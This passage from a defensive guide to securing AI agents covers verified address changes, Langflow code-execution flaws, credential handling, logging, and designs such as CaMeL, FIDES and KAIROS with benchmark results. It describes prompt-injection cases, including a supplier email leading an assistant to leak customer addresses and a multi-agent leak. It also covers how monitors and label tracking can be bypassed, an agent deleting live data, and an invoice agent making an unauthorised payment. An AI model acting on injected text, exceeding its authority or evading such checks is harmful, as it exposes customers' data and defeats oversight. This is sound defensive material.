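Backups need to survive the loss of the original. Crane complains that Railway kept its ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so that deleting the volume deleted both. Railway responds that it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway doesn't specify in its accounts which copy it used. A customer can avoid depending on either kind of backup by keeping another copy with a different provider, protected by a password that the application and its agents never receive.

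A restore should also leave the damaged database intact, so that staff can compare it with the restored copy and keep recent genuine changes. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command that does this by restoring the data to a separate service. The same set of commands manages backups and their schedules, and Railway offers it to agents as well as people. An agent with access to those commands may be able to weaken the backups meant to protect against its own mistakes.

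Backups are much better at repairing deletion than falsification. Suppose the firm finds a false address that has been in an order for 30 days. If it makes 300 changes a day, restoring the database to the day before the error would discard about 9,000 genuine changes. The history table and provenance labels let staff correct the one order instead. A poisoned memory entry poses a similar problem, because every backup made since it arrived may contain it.

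### An address change from email to record

A customer whose washing machine is beyond repair emails the firm to say she has moved and wants the replacement sent to her new home. The mail software checks the sender's domain and identifies her account, as it does for an order lookup. The model reads the email and calls `request_address_change` with the order number, house number and postcode.

Ordinary code confirms that the order belongs to her account and that the appliance hasn't left the warehouse. It looks up the full address in a postal directory, so nobody can hide a sentence in the street name. It then saves a pending change with both addresses and a provenance label.

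Next, the software sends a text message to the phone number on her account and asks her to confirm the new address. The number must have been on the account for at least 30 days, and the assistant has no operation for changing it. Once she confirms, a staff member compares the request with her email on the approval screen. Approval starts the transaction, which runs under an account that the assistant can't use. If she doesn't confirm within two days, the request expires.

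The phone confirmation protects against a thief who has taken over her mailbox. The thief's email would come from the right domain and concern the right order, so it would look like an ordinary request to a reviewer. The table shows how the controls deal with this and other false requests.

| False request | What stops it | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks to redirect someone else's order | The ownership check | A refused call, with the sender's account and the order number |
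| A stranger forges the customer's email address | The domain check | A rejected email and no tool call |
| Injected text asks for every order to go to one address | The single-order operation and the ownership check | One or more refused calls from the same email |
| The model picks an old address from the customer's signature | The customer or the reviewer | A rejected change, with the email and the model's call |
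| A thief controls the customer's mailbox | The text message | A pending change that expires without confirmation |
| A thief controls both the mailbox and the phone | Probably nothing | A change that looks normal until the customer complains |

In the last case the firm can still limit the loss. It could hold expensive appliances for a day after an address change, or ask the driver to check the customer's identity. Both would annoy honest customers, so the firm might reserve them for orders above a certain value.

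For each address change, the log should link the email, the verified account, the model's call, each check's result, the confirmation, the reviewer, and the old and new addresses. The assistant's account can't edit the log. Every night, a short program compares the addresses that changed in the orders table with the list of approved requests. If a changed address has no approved request, something wrote to the table by another route, perhaps using the first version's old database account. The developers can test the comparison by changing a dummy order's address directly in the table and checking that the program reports it the next morning.

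## Securing the servers, network and credentials underneath

The checks on an address change protect the repair firm only if the request comes through the assistant. Someone who can run code on the firm's server, or has the right database password, can edit the order directly. Such an attack needs no language model, and only 41 of the 2,888 flaws that Ma and colleagues reviewed needed one.

Suppose the firm's developers built an early prototype in Langflow, an open-source tool for assembling AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen, and left it running on a rented cloud server. Nobody uses the prototype any more, but it still holds a key for the model provider and a password for the orders database.

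### A code checker that ran the code

Each box in Langflow has Python code behind it, which users can edit. The server can check this code for mistakes before anyone uses it. Until 2026 the checker did this partly by running the definition of each function it received. Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, even though it doesn't run the function's body at that point. An attacker could put hostile code in those parts, and the checker would run it.

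Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, reported that the checker also didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach a Langflow server could take it over. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. More than 500 Langflow servers were visible on the internet at the time.

Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required a login to use the checker, which still ran the code it checked. Sunkavally noted that an ordinary user could still exploit it to gain an administrator's powers. But Langflow already let every logged-in user run code on the server by design, without a sandbox, so the remaining flaw gave them no new powers. Leaving it in place is reasonable if the operator trusts every user with the whole server and the login keeps everyone else out.

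### The automatic login

Langflow has a setting that automatically logs visitors in as a superuser, an administrator with full powers. It was on by default, which is convenient for a developer trying the program on a laptop but left many servers without an effective login. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*, anyone who could reach such a server could get a superuser token that lasted 365 days.

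IBM, which handles reports of Langflow flaws, published two bulletins about the code checker on 2 July 2026. *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) covers CVE-2026-8481, which let any logged-in user run code with the server's privileges. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) covers CVE-2026-9198, in which an attacker uses the automatic login and then the checker. This second flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 with default settings, so the 2025 patch may have made little difference on those servers.

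Version 1.10.1 changed the checker to compile the code without running it, which has a minor drawback. IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* explains that the checker had run definitions to find import errors, meaning references to missing software, and some of these will probably now surface later.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) reports that VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, classified the original flaw as missing authentication, while the US government's vulnerability database classified it as code injection. Both were right, but the 2025 patch dealt only with the missing authentication. Adding a login limits who can reach a dangerous operation, but any later mistake in the login exposes the operation again. Before adding one, a developer should therefore ask whether the operation needs to exist.

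### Attacks on Langflow, and the fixes in version 1.13.0

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added CVE-2025-3248 in May 2025 and, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198*, the automatic-login flaw on 4 August 2026.

In September 2026 attackers were using another flaw in the same checker, CVE-2026-0768. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that they were looking for secret keys, remote-login access and environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords). The flaw affects versions up to 1.4.2, and attackers can exploit it without logging in, even though version 1.3.0 had added a login requirement. Automatic login is a likely explanation.

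SecurityWeek also reports more than 15,000 successful attacks on Langflow through three flaws. That count comes from VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* and covers attacks on the company's own decoy servers. It is good evidence that attackers are interested in Langflow, but it doesn't measure how many businesses they harmed.

At least one victim has lost data through the 2025 Langflow flaw. ManageEngine's *JADEPUFFER ransomware* describes how criminals used an AI agent to break in through it. The agent collected credentials, moved to a separate production server and encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records. It displayed the encryption key once and never stored it, so paying a ransom might not have recovered the records. By 20 July 2026, nearly 16 months after the release of version 1.3.0, the attackers had returned to the same Langflow server with better ransomware.

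Other Langflow flaws did involve a model. Langflow's built-in assistant writes the code for new boxes, or components. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes CVE-2026-9196, in which the server ran this code while validating it, so the code could read files or send data out before the user was asked to approve it. IBM recommends version 1.11.0 or later for this and six other code-execution flaws.

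Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, repaired the assistant again. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that someone with a low-privileged account could get the assistant to generate or submit component code that ran operating-system commands. Version 1.13.0 also fixed two flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. IBM attributes one of the flaws in that bulletin to an earlier, incomplete repair of the automatic login, which version 1.13.0 turns off by default.

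| Flaw | Who could run code on the server | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Anyone who could reach it | 1.3.0, by adding a login |
| CVE-2026-8481 | Any logged-in user | 1.10.1, by no longer running the code |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Anyone, if automatic login was on | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-9196 | A logged-in user, through the assistant | 1.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | A low-privileged user, through the assistant | 1.13.0 |
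| CVE-2026-110186 | Anyone who could reach it | 1.13.0 |

### Patching, and what a patch leaves behind

Operators had little time to patch the 2025 flaw. Langflow's developers added the fix to the public code on 5 March and released it on 31 March. The CVE record appeared on 7 April, and someone had published a working attack by 9 April. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May, so a firm that waited for that listing before patching would have been exposed for 26 days after the attack became public.

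A flaw's appearance in the catalogue is a good reason to fix it quickly, but waiting for a listing is risky because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses trying to exploit another Langflow flaw between 19 and 31 August, and the catalogue still didn't include that flaw on 27 August. Severity scores can also mislead. IBM gave the checker flaw that requires a login 9.9 and the one that doesn't 9.8, although the second is more urgent for most firms.

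Updating within the same release series may leave known flaws unfixed. Langflow 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 but still contains the flaws that 1.13.0 fixes. An administrator has to compare the installed version with the fixed one in the bulletin.

CrowdSec's flaw let a stranger read files on the server, including the key that signs login tokens. Anyone who copied that key can keep making valid tokens after the upgrade. CrowdSec therefore advises changing the key, but only after upgrading, because an attacker could otherwise read the new key too. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, recommends also treating the stored keys for model providers and databases as stolen if the server was open to the internet.

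The repair firm has no use for its prototype, so it should delete the server and replace every key the prototype held. To find servers it has forgotten, the firm can compare its cloud provider's bill with its list of known servers each month. The work is tedious, but it would probably have found this one.

### Model files that run code

A team that runs its own models also has to load them from files. A model consists mostly of numbers, but many older model file formats can store any Python object. Python's pickle format, for example, saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and one of those steps can call a function. The loading program follows these steps, so an attacker who wrote the file can make the program run a function of their choice before the model processes any input.

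Ma and colleagues cite two flaws of this kind. CVE-2024-11394 is the Transformers flaw mentioned earlier, which involved files for models built with Trax, another machine learning library. CVE-2024-12029 is in InvokeAI, a program for generating images. A user could trigger either flaw just by opening a file from an attacker.

Safer formats such as safetensors store only a model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to run. This removes the main danger, though a malformed file could still do harm through a bug in the loader. Some models also come with separate Python code that the library must run, and a safe weight format doesn't protect against that code. Converting an old file is risky too, because the converter has to load it first, so a team should do this in a sandbox without a network connection.

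A digital signature lets the team confirm that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't establish that the signer is honest or careful, or that nobody has stolen the key. Neither a signature nor a safe file format tests how the model behaves, so a correctly signed file in a safe format can still contain a model that someone trained to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase.

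A file check has to hash the whole file and compare the whole hash. Langflow had an optional mode that ran only components whose code matched a trusted template. According to IBM's August bulletin, the software compared only part of each hash, so an attacker could write hostile code whose hash matched on that part. The repair firm uses a commercial model over the internet, so it has no model files to secure. If it later downloads a small model to sort emails, it should choose a safe format, record the file's full hash and load the model under an account that can't reach the orders database.

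### Outbound connections

Server-side request forgery, the attack tested on TicketOracle's assistant, is also common in ordinary code. Ma and colleagues mention a case in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers. An ordinary request parameter controlled where LiteLLM sent the request.

The application can check each address before connecting, but every component has to call the check. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery* reports that several components never called Langflow's check, and that one of them also followed redirects, which can let a permitted site send the server to a forbidden one. Developers may also forget the check when they add new components.

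A firewall outside the application applies to every component, including ones the developers have forgotten. It also checks each connection the server actually makes, so a redirect to a forbidden address fails. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing a short list of trusted destinations. Unless there is a clear need, the rules should block the server's connections to itself, to private addresses and internal names, and to administrative services.

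The rules should also block access to cloud credential services unless the application needs them. Most cloud providers run one at an address that only the rented server can reach, and it gives temporary keys to programs on that server. An attacker who tricks a carelessly built web-fetching tool into requesting that address could get the keys and use them to access the company's cloud account. Some providers now offer a version that requires an extra step, which blocks simple forged requests but doesn't stop code already running on the server from getting the keys.

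Refusing outbound connections by default causes some legitimate connections to fail at first. For example, price quotes stop working when a supplier moves its service to a new address, or a software library can't download an update. The team can spend two weeks recording the connections the application makes, then decide which ones to allow. It should question each entry, since the recording would also include connections made by an attacker already in the system. If staff respond to every failure by allowing all of a cloud provider's addresses, an attacker can rent a server from the same provider and send stolen data there.

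A firewall also can't distinguish proper from improper use of a permitted service. If the assistant may send email, an attacker can try to use an injection to send data by email, so the firm's software fixes the recipient. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian see only a small role for network rules against SQL injection, hostile scripts in web pages, and lookups of other people's records. Those attacks can succeed without any unusual connection.

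### Internal administration pages

Developers often leave an administration page without a login because only the firm's own machines can reach it. TicketOracle's administrative service had no login, and the assistant ran on a machine that could reach it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise that such pages require authentication and check the user's permissions, whatever network the request comes from. The assistant should not have a login for these pages.

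The page must also refuse a request when it can't tell who sent it. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a fault that let such requests through. When one optional feature was on, the software omitted a default setting from those that required a key, and it treated callers without a login as the superuser. An earlier repair had missed this case. The firm can test its own pages by requesting each one with no login, then with an ordinary technician's login. Each page should refuse both requests. The firm should repeat the test after every upgrade, because an upgrade can change a default.

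### Credentials the model never sees

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a program access to something. A stolen credential can do more damage than the flaw that exposed it, because the thief can keep using it from another machine after the firm has repaired the server. To limit this damage, a credential should expire soon, grant little access, and be stored where neither the model nor generated code can read it.

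A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime stays valid for half that lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and about six months for Langflow's 365-day token. Short lifetimes help little while the attacker still controls the server, because the attacker can request a new token whenever the application can. They also require an issuing service that works around the clock, because everything that depends on the service fails when it does.

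Giving a credential a narrow scope limits the damage even during an attack. The token that deleted PocketOS's data was meant for managing web domains, but it could do anything in the account. A team should test what a new credential can do, because its name may describe only its intended use. For example, the team can try to read a database table with a key meant only for sending text messages.

The model doesn't need to see any credentials. It writes a tool call without them, and ordinary code adds the key just before making the request. If the key is in the prompt, an injected instruction may get the model to repeat it, and the key will also end up in conversation logs.

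A key kept out of the prompt is still exposed if a tool can read it from the machine. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* examines a version of Claude Code that runs automatically in GitHub projects and may read comments from strangers. The software could remove secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but its file-reading tool did not have that protection and could read the project's key for Anthropic's service. Restricting that tool could close this route, but another tool might have the same gap, so it is safer to keep the key off the machine.

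One way to keep a service's key away from an agent is to use a proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's request, checks the destination and adds the key. An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the service through the proxy, within whatever limits it enforces, but can't steal the key. The proxy becomes a valuable target and needs careful patching.

Encrypting stored credentials protects them in a stolen backup if the encryption key is kept elsewhere. But the server must be able to decrypt the passwords it uses, so code running as the application can usually decrypt them too. The encryption key may also be weak. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports that Langflow generated its key with a random-number generator unsuitable for security when an administrator's secret was shorter than 32 characters.

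The repair firm divides its connections and credentials as follows.

| Component | Permitted connections | Credentials | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Proxy and orders database | A database account limited to the named operations | One hour |
| Proxy | Model provider, mail server, postal directory, text-message service and parts supplier | One key for each service, with a spending limit where available | 30 to 90 days, since these suppliers don't issue shorter ones |
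| Address approval | Orders database | An account that can apply an approved address change | One hour |
| Report sandbox | None | None | Not applicable |
| Office administration page | Orders database | The staff member's own login | One working day |

The proxy's keys stay valid the longest, so the firm runs no generated code on the proxy and lets no model choose where it sends requests. The firm also sets an alert for unusual spending, because someone who steals the model provider's key may only want free use of the model.

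### Logs that lead back to an input

After an incident, somebody at the firm will have to find out which text caused an action. The logs of the mail server, application, database and firewall each hold part of the answer, but matching them by time alone is slow and unreliable when the assistant handles several emails at once. The software therefore gives each incoming email or staff request a number and attaches it to everything that follows. Under that number, it records:

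- the source and hash of every piece of text in the prompt, including order records, memory entries and tool descriptions
- the version of the model and of the firm's instructions
- each tool call as the model wrote it, and as the software ran it after the checks
- the name of the credential used, but never the credential itself
- every database change and network connection, including refused ones

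If the firewall blocks a connection to an unfamiliar address, developers can use the number logged with the block to find the tool call responsible and the prompt that led to it. That prompt might contain a customer's email, an order record and four tool descriptions, and the log can't show which of these the model was following. The developers can replay the request in a test system, leaving out one piece at a time and running each version several times because the model's output varies. If the strange call disappears only when the email is missing, the email is the likely cause. If the order record is responsible, its provenance label shows who supplied the text, perhaps months earlier.

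The assistant's own account is no substitute for these records, since only the server's log revealed TicketOracle's blind requests.

GajShield's *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws* says that some attackers reportedly switched off Linux's audit logging after breaking in. The firm should send its logs immediately to a separate machine, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. It should also set up an alert for when a busy server suddenly stops sending logs.

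The logs also need protection because they contain customers' messages. The firm can keep hashes and reference numbers for two years and delete the full text sooner, but it may then be unable to replay an old attack. Log entries are also untrusted input if someone later asks a model to summarise them, because they contain whatever an attacker wrote.

Some entries will have no request number. If the repair firm's firewall blocks a connection without a number, the assistant's normal software probably didn't make it. The developers should then disconnect the server and look for an intruder before they read customers' emails. Indusface advises Langflow operators to look for unexpected programs started by the service, unusual reads of secret files and unexpected outbound connections.

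## One central policy or controls in every component

By now the repair firm has checks in its order lookup, report sandbox, web pages, database, address-change procedure and firewall. Each has its own rules, and a new developer has to learn all of them. The firm could instead send every action through one checkpoint and write the policy once.

The firm must choose between these approaches for its next project. The office manager wants an assistant that reads suppliers' emails, looks up orders and writes replies. It will use the manager's permissions, which cover every order, so the ownership check that protects customers from each other will hardly restrict it.

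### The case for one checkpoint

Developers easily forget checks that are scattered across components. Langflow's check on web addresses and Railway's delay on deletions were both sensible, but neither applied to every route. If every action passes through one point, the existing rules apply to a new tool from the start.

A single checkpoint also produces a single log and can consider the whole task. It can compare a payment with the request that started the work, or stop an agent that reads customers' addresses and then emails an outsider. The database and the mail server couldn't connect those two steps, because the database receives only the query and the mail server receives only the message.

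Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) explains that it must run on every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to validate. One small program is easier to inspect than six sets of rules written by different developers.

### A gateway for tool calls

The simplest central design is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends combining one with a register of approved tools, so that an agent can't use just any tool it finds. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway. The gateway determines which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, then checks the call against the policy. It forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for approval, and records the decision.

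Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested two controls that a gateway could apply. A confirmation gate blocked calls to high-risk tools unless the platform itself had recorded the user's consent. A parameter check limited what a call could contain, for example by allowing only listed recipients. Without any defence, a third of the attacks succeeded. The parameter check alone reduced this to 6.7%, and the gate alone stopped every attack. When an attacker rewrote the attacks over seven rounds, 30% eventually got past the parameter check, but none got past the gate.

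A hardened prompt combined with a keyword filter also stopped every attack, but it blocked all 20 harmless tasks. Judging a defense therefore requires both the attack rate and the number of tasks completed.

Yin also ran the gate and parameter check on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% without a defence. The successful attacks used password changes, which the gateway didn't block because no rule covered them.

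### Deciding before the model reads the email

A gateway checks actions after the model has chosen them, while other designs limit which actions the model can choose. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

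| Pattern | What the model does | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile user can request any listed action |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes the list of tool calls before reading any results | The contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Reads each document in a separate call that returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
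| Dual LLM | Plans using the names of stored values, while a second model reads the values | The values |
| Code, then execute | Writes a complete program before reading any results | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Writes its answer after the software has removed the user's message | The answer, if the retrieved data is hostile |

The repair firm's four fixed reports already follow the action-selector pattern. Map-reduce would suit the recruiter whose system scores CVs, because an instruction hidden in one CV could raise only that candidate's score. The manager's assistant handles less predictable requests, so the code-then-execute pattern fits it better.

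### CaMeL's program and labels

Google DeepMind published the best-known version of that pattern, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to tell the parts supplier the delivery date for the order mentioned in today's email. The privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program along these lines:

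```python
email = read_email(sender="parts supplier", date="today")
order = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
day = delivery_date(order)
send_email(to=address_book("parts supplier"), body=day)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people who may read it.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the order number that comes back. The privileged model never receives this number.
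3. It looks up the delivery date, which inherits the labels of both the email and the order record.
4. Before sending the reply, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy function, which allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step that sends out customers' addresses, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The instruction might still get the quarantined model to return a different order number. The policy in step 4 guards against altered values like this one. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an injection alters a recipient's address and the policy blocks the transfer.

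CaMeL checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for an hour before the interpreter refuses its last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible steps and tests rules such as "approval must come before this action" on every path. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets that path as feedback and repairs the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

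The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still labelled "public". Repeated attempts can leak more, because the tracking doesn't cover the ordinary code that repeats blocked runs. An attacker can't easily exploit either gap, since the privileged model writes the program without reading strangers' text. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. Attacks on that agent still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

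### FIDES and labels that combine

CaMeL has to write its program without knowing what the email contains, whereas Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. In FIDES, every piece of data carries a trust label and a list of permitted readers (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

The labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If the manager and technicians may read an order note, and the manager and supplier may read an email, only the manager may read a summary of both:

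{manager, technicians} ∩ {manager, supplier} = {manager}

Two policies use these labels. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action only if the decision and its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows it to send data out only if every recipient is on the list of readers. A developer can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

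With labels alone, an agent would become nearly useless after opening its first email, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. When the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model can answer yes or no to a narrow question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. An injection can make that answer wrong, but it can't pass an instruction to the main model through a yes or no.

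FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Garby and colleagues add that exceptions for short answers are hard to audit, because a single run doesn't show whether a permitted "yes" was harmless or a leak.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A small firm may lack the skills to build either system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply on paper. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

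- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The manager's assistant has all three. The firm could let it read only emails from verified colleagues, block its access to the orders, or have the manager approve every reply. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

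The rule is quick to apply but doesn't distinguish between moving an appointment and deleting a database. It also would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent deleted live data without any hostile input. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

### Holding an action until its effect is clear

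CaMeL and FIDES need control over how the agent plans and calls tools, so they can't be used with many commercial agents. KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, instead runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request has to pass a monitor outside that machine. The monitor therefore covers scripts that the agent writes and runs, which a gateway for tool calls would miss.

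The monitor's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. The monitor allows or refuses most actions immediately and holds the doubtful ones. Suppose an online guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides recommend such scripts, so KAIROS holds the change, making it in a temporary copy while the agent continues. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks that request. The attempt also gives a second model, which reviews held actions, good reason to discard the script.

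The monitor can't postpone an action when the agent needs its real result. With a network request, for example, it has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. The reviewing model also reads untrusted text, so an injection could cause it to approve an action it should reject. Hempel and colleagues limit this risk by letting the model decide only on actions that the policy doesn't already allow or forbid.

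### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks in four groups: office work, banking, travel, and the workplace messaging service Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026) used it to compare its own design with CaMeL and with Progent, which checks each tool call against a permission policy. The table gives results from three studies. The completion rates from Costa and colleagues are averages of the four groups.

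| Study | Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Basic agent without checks | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 24 of 629 | 61% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 61% |
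| Hempel and colleagues | No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Hempel and colleagues | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the models and attacks differ between studies. In each study, the designs that stopped every attack also completed the fewest tasks. KAIROS seems to avoid this trade-off by holding doubtful actions. A strict version that refused them was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of tasks.

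The result for FIDES depends on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas an operator has to work out in advance which fields a stranger could control. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, while in the SecureClaw comparison it completed 29 of 97 tasks. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing design, who had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. CaMeL's policies probably explain part of the difference, since Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

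CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to every agent in systems where several agents share the work. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests left CaMeL's data policies off, so a firm that used them might see a larger drop.

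Token use also varies with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The token overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which calls its planner again at every step. A fake cookie notice on a web page could still mislead the agent.

AgentDojo is becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, though they warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 9.0% of the time on the newer and harder *AgentDyn* (2026), compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

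An agent that resists every attack on AgentDojo may still be unsafe in other ways. According to *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only from 17.2% to 15.9%. In runs without an attack, it reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 24.6% for undefended agents to 23.3%.

### What a central check misses

In the supplier's email example, CaMeL stops a hidden instruction from adding a step, but the email can still name the wrong order. The assistant should disclose a delivery date only if the order includes parts from that supplier. That information is in the orders database, not in the text of the tool call, so either the lookup has to make this check or the central policy has to query the same records.

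The technicians' question box has the same problem on a larger scale. A gateway can read the text of a query, but the rows the query returns also depend on row-level security, views, stored functions and the current data. To predict the result, the gateway would have to copy the database's rules and keep the copy up to date.

A central check can also interpret text differently from the program that receives it. The flawed AWS server checked a line as one command, but the shell then ran it as two. A gateway that read the line as one command would have made the same mistake. In the vLLM flaw, the parser ran hostile code while turning the model's text into a tool call, so a gateway that checked only finished calls would have acted too late.

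Even a correct and permitted call can trigger a flaw inside the tool, like the one in Langroid's expression evaluator. For example, a gateway might approve "fill in this template" as one of the safest actions, and an unsafe template engine could then run a command hidden in the text.

Some attacks never reach the checkpoint, such as the Langflow break-ins or a change made with a stolen database password. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that an agent's actions can't leave its virtual machine without passing the monitor, and they exclude attacks that break out of the machine. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that access rules for retrieved documents don't protect a secret that a developer put in the system prompt.

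These gaps support the claim that a single central policy is not enough. The job-board study also supports it, since none of its four defences stopped all seven attacks. OpenAI likewise concludes that "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe". It advises developers to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system, for example, enforces the payment threshold.

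### What local checks miss

Controls in every component are not enough either. Suppose the supplier's email contains a request for the manager's assistant to send all customers' addresses, on the pretext of planning deliveries. The order lookup allows the request because the manager may see every order. The mail tool allows the reply because the supplier is an approved contact. The firm loses its customer list even though both checks worked correctly.

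Preventing this leak requires a record of where the request and the data came from. A check that uses this record could block the request to send the addresses because it came from the supplier, or because the supplier isn't allowed to read them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxes that permit email.

The problem can arise without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an agent assigned to process invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But nobody had authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for a new commitment.

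Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a multi-agent system can fail even when each agent has a strong local control. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A database record contained a hidden instruction. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the record as untrusted data and followed their original programs. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

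The label was lost when the text passed between agents. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool's result. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the shared labels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but every attack that got past the separately protected agents relied on labels being lost between them.

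The repair firm therefore divides the checks on the manager's assistant according to which component has the necessary information.

| Question | Where the firm checks it |
|---|---|
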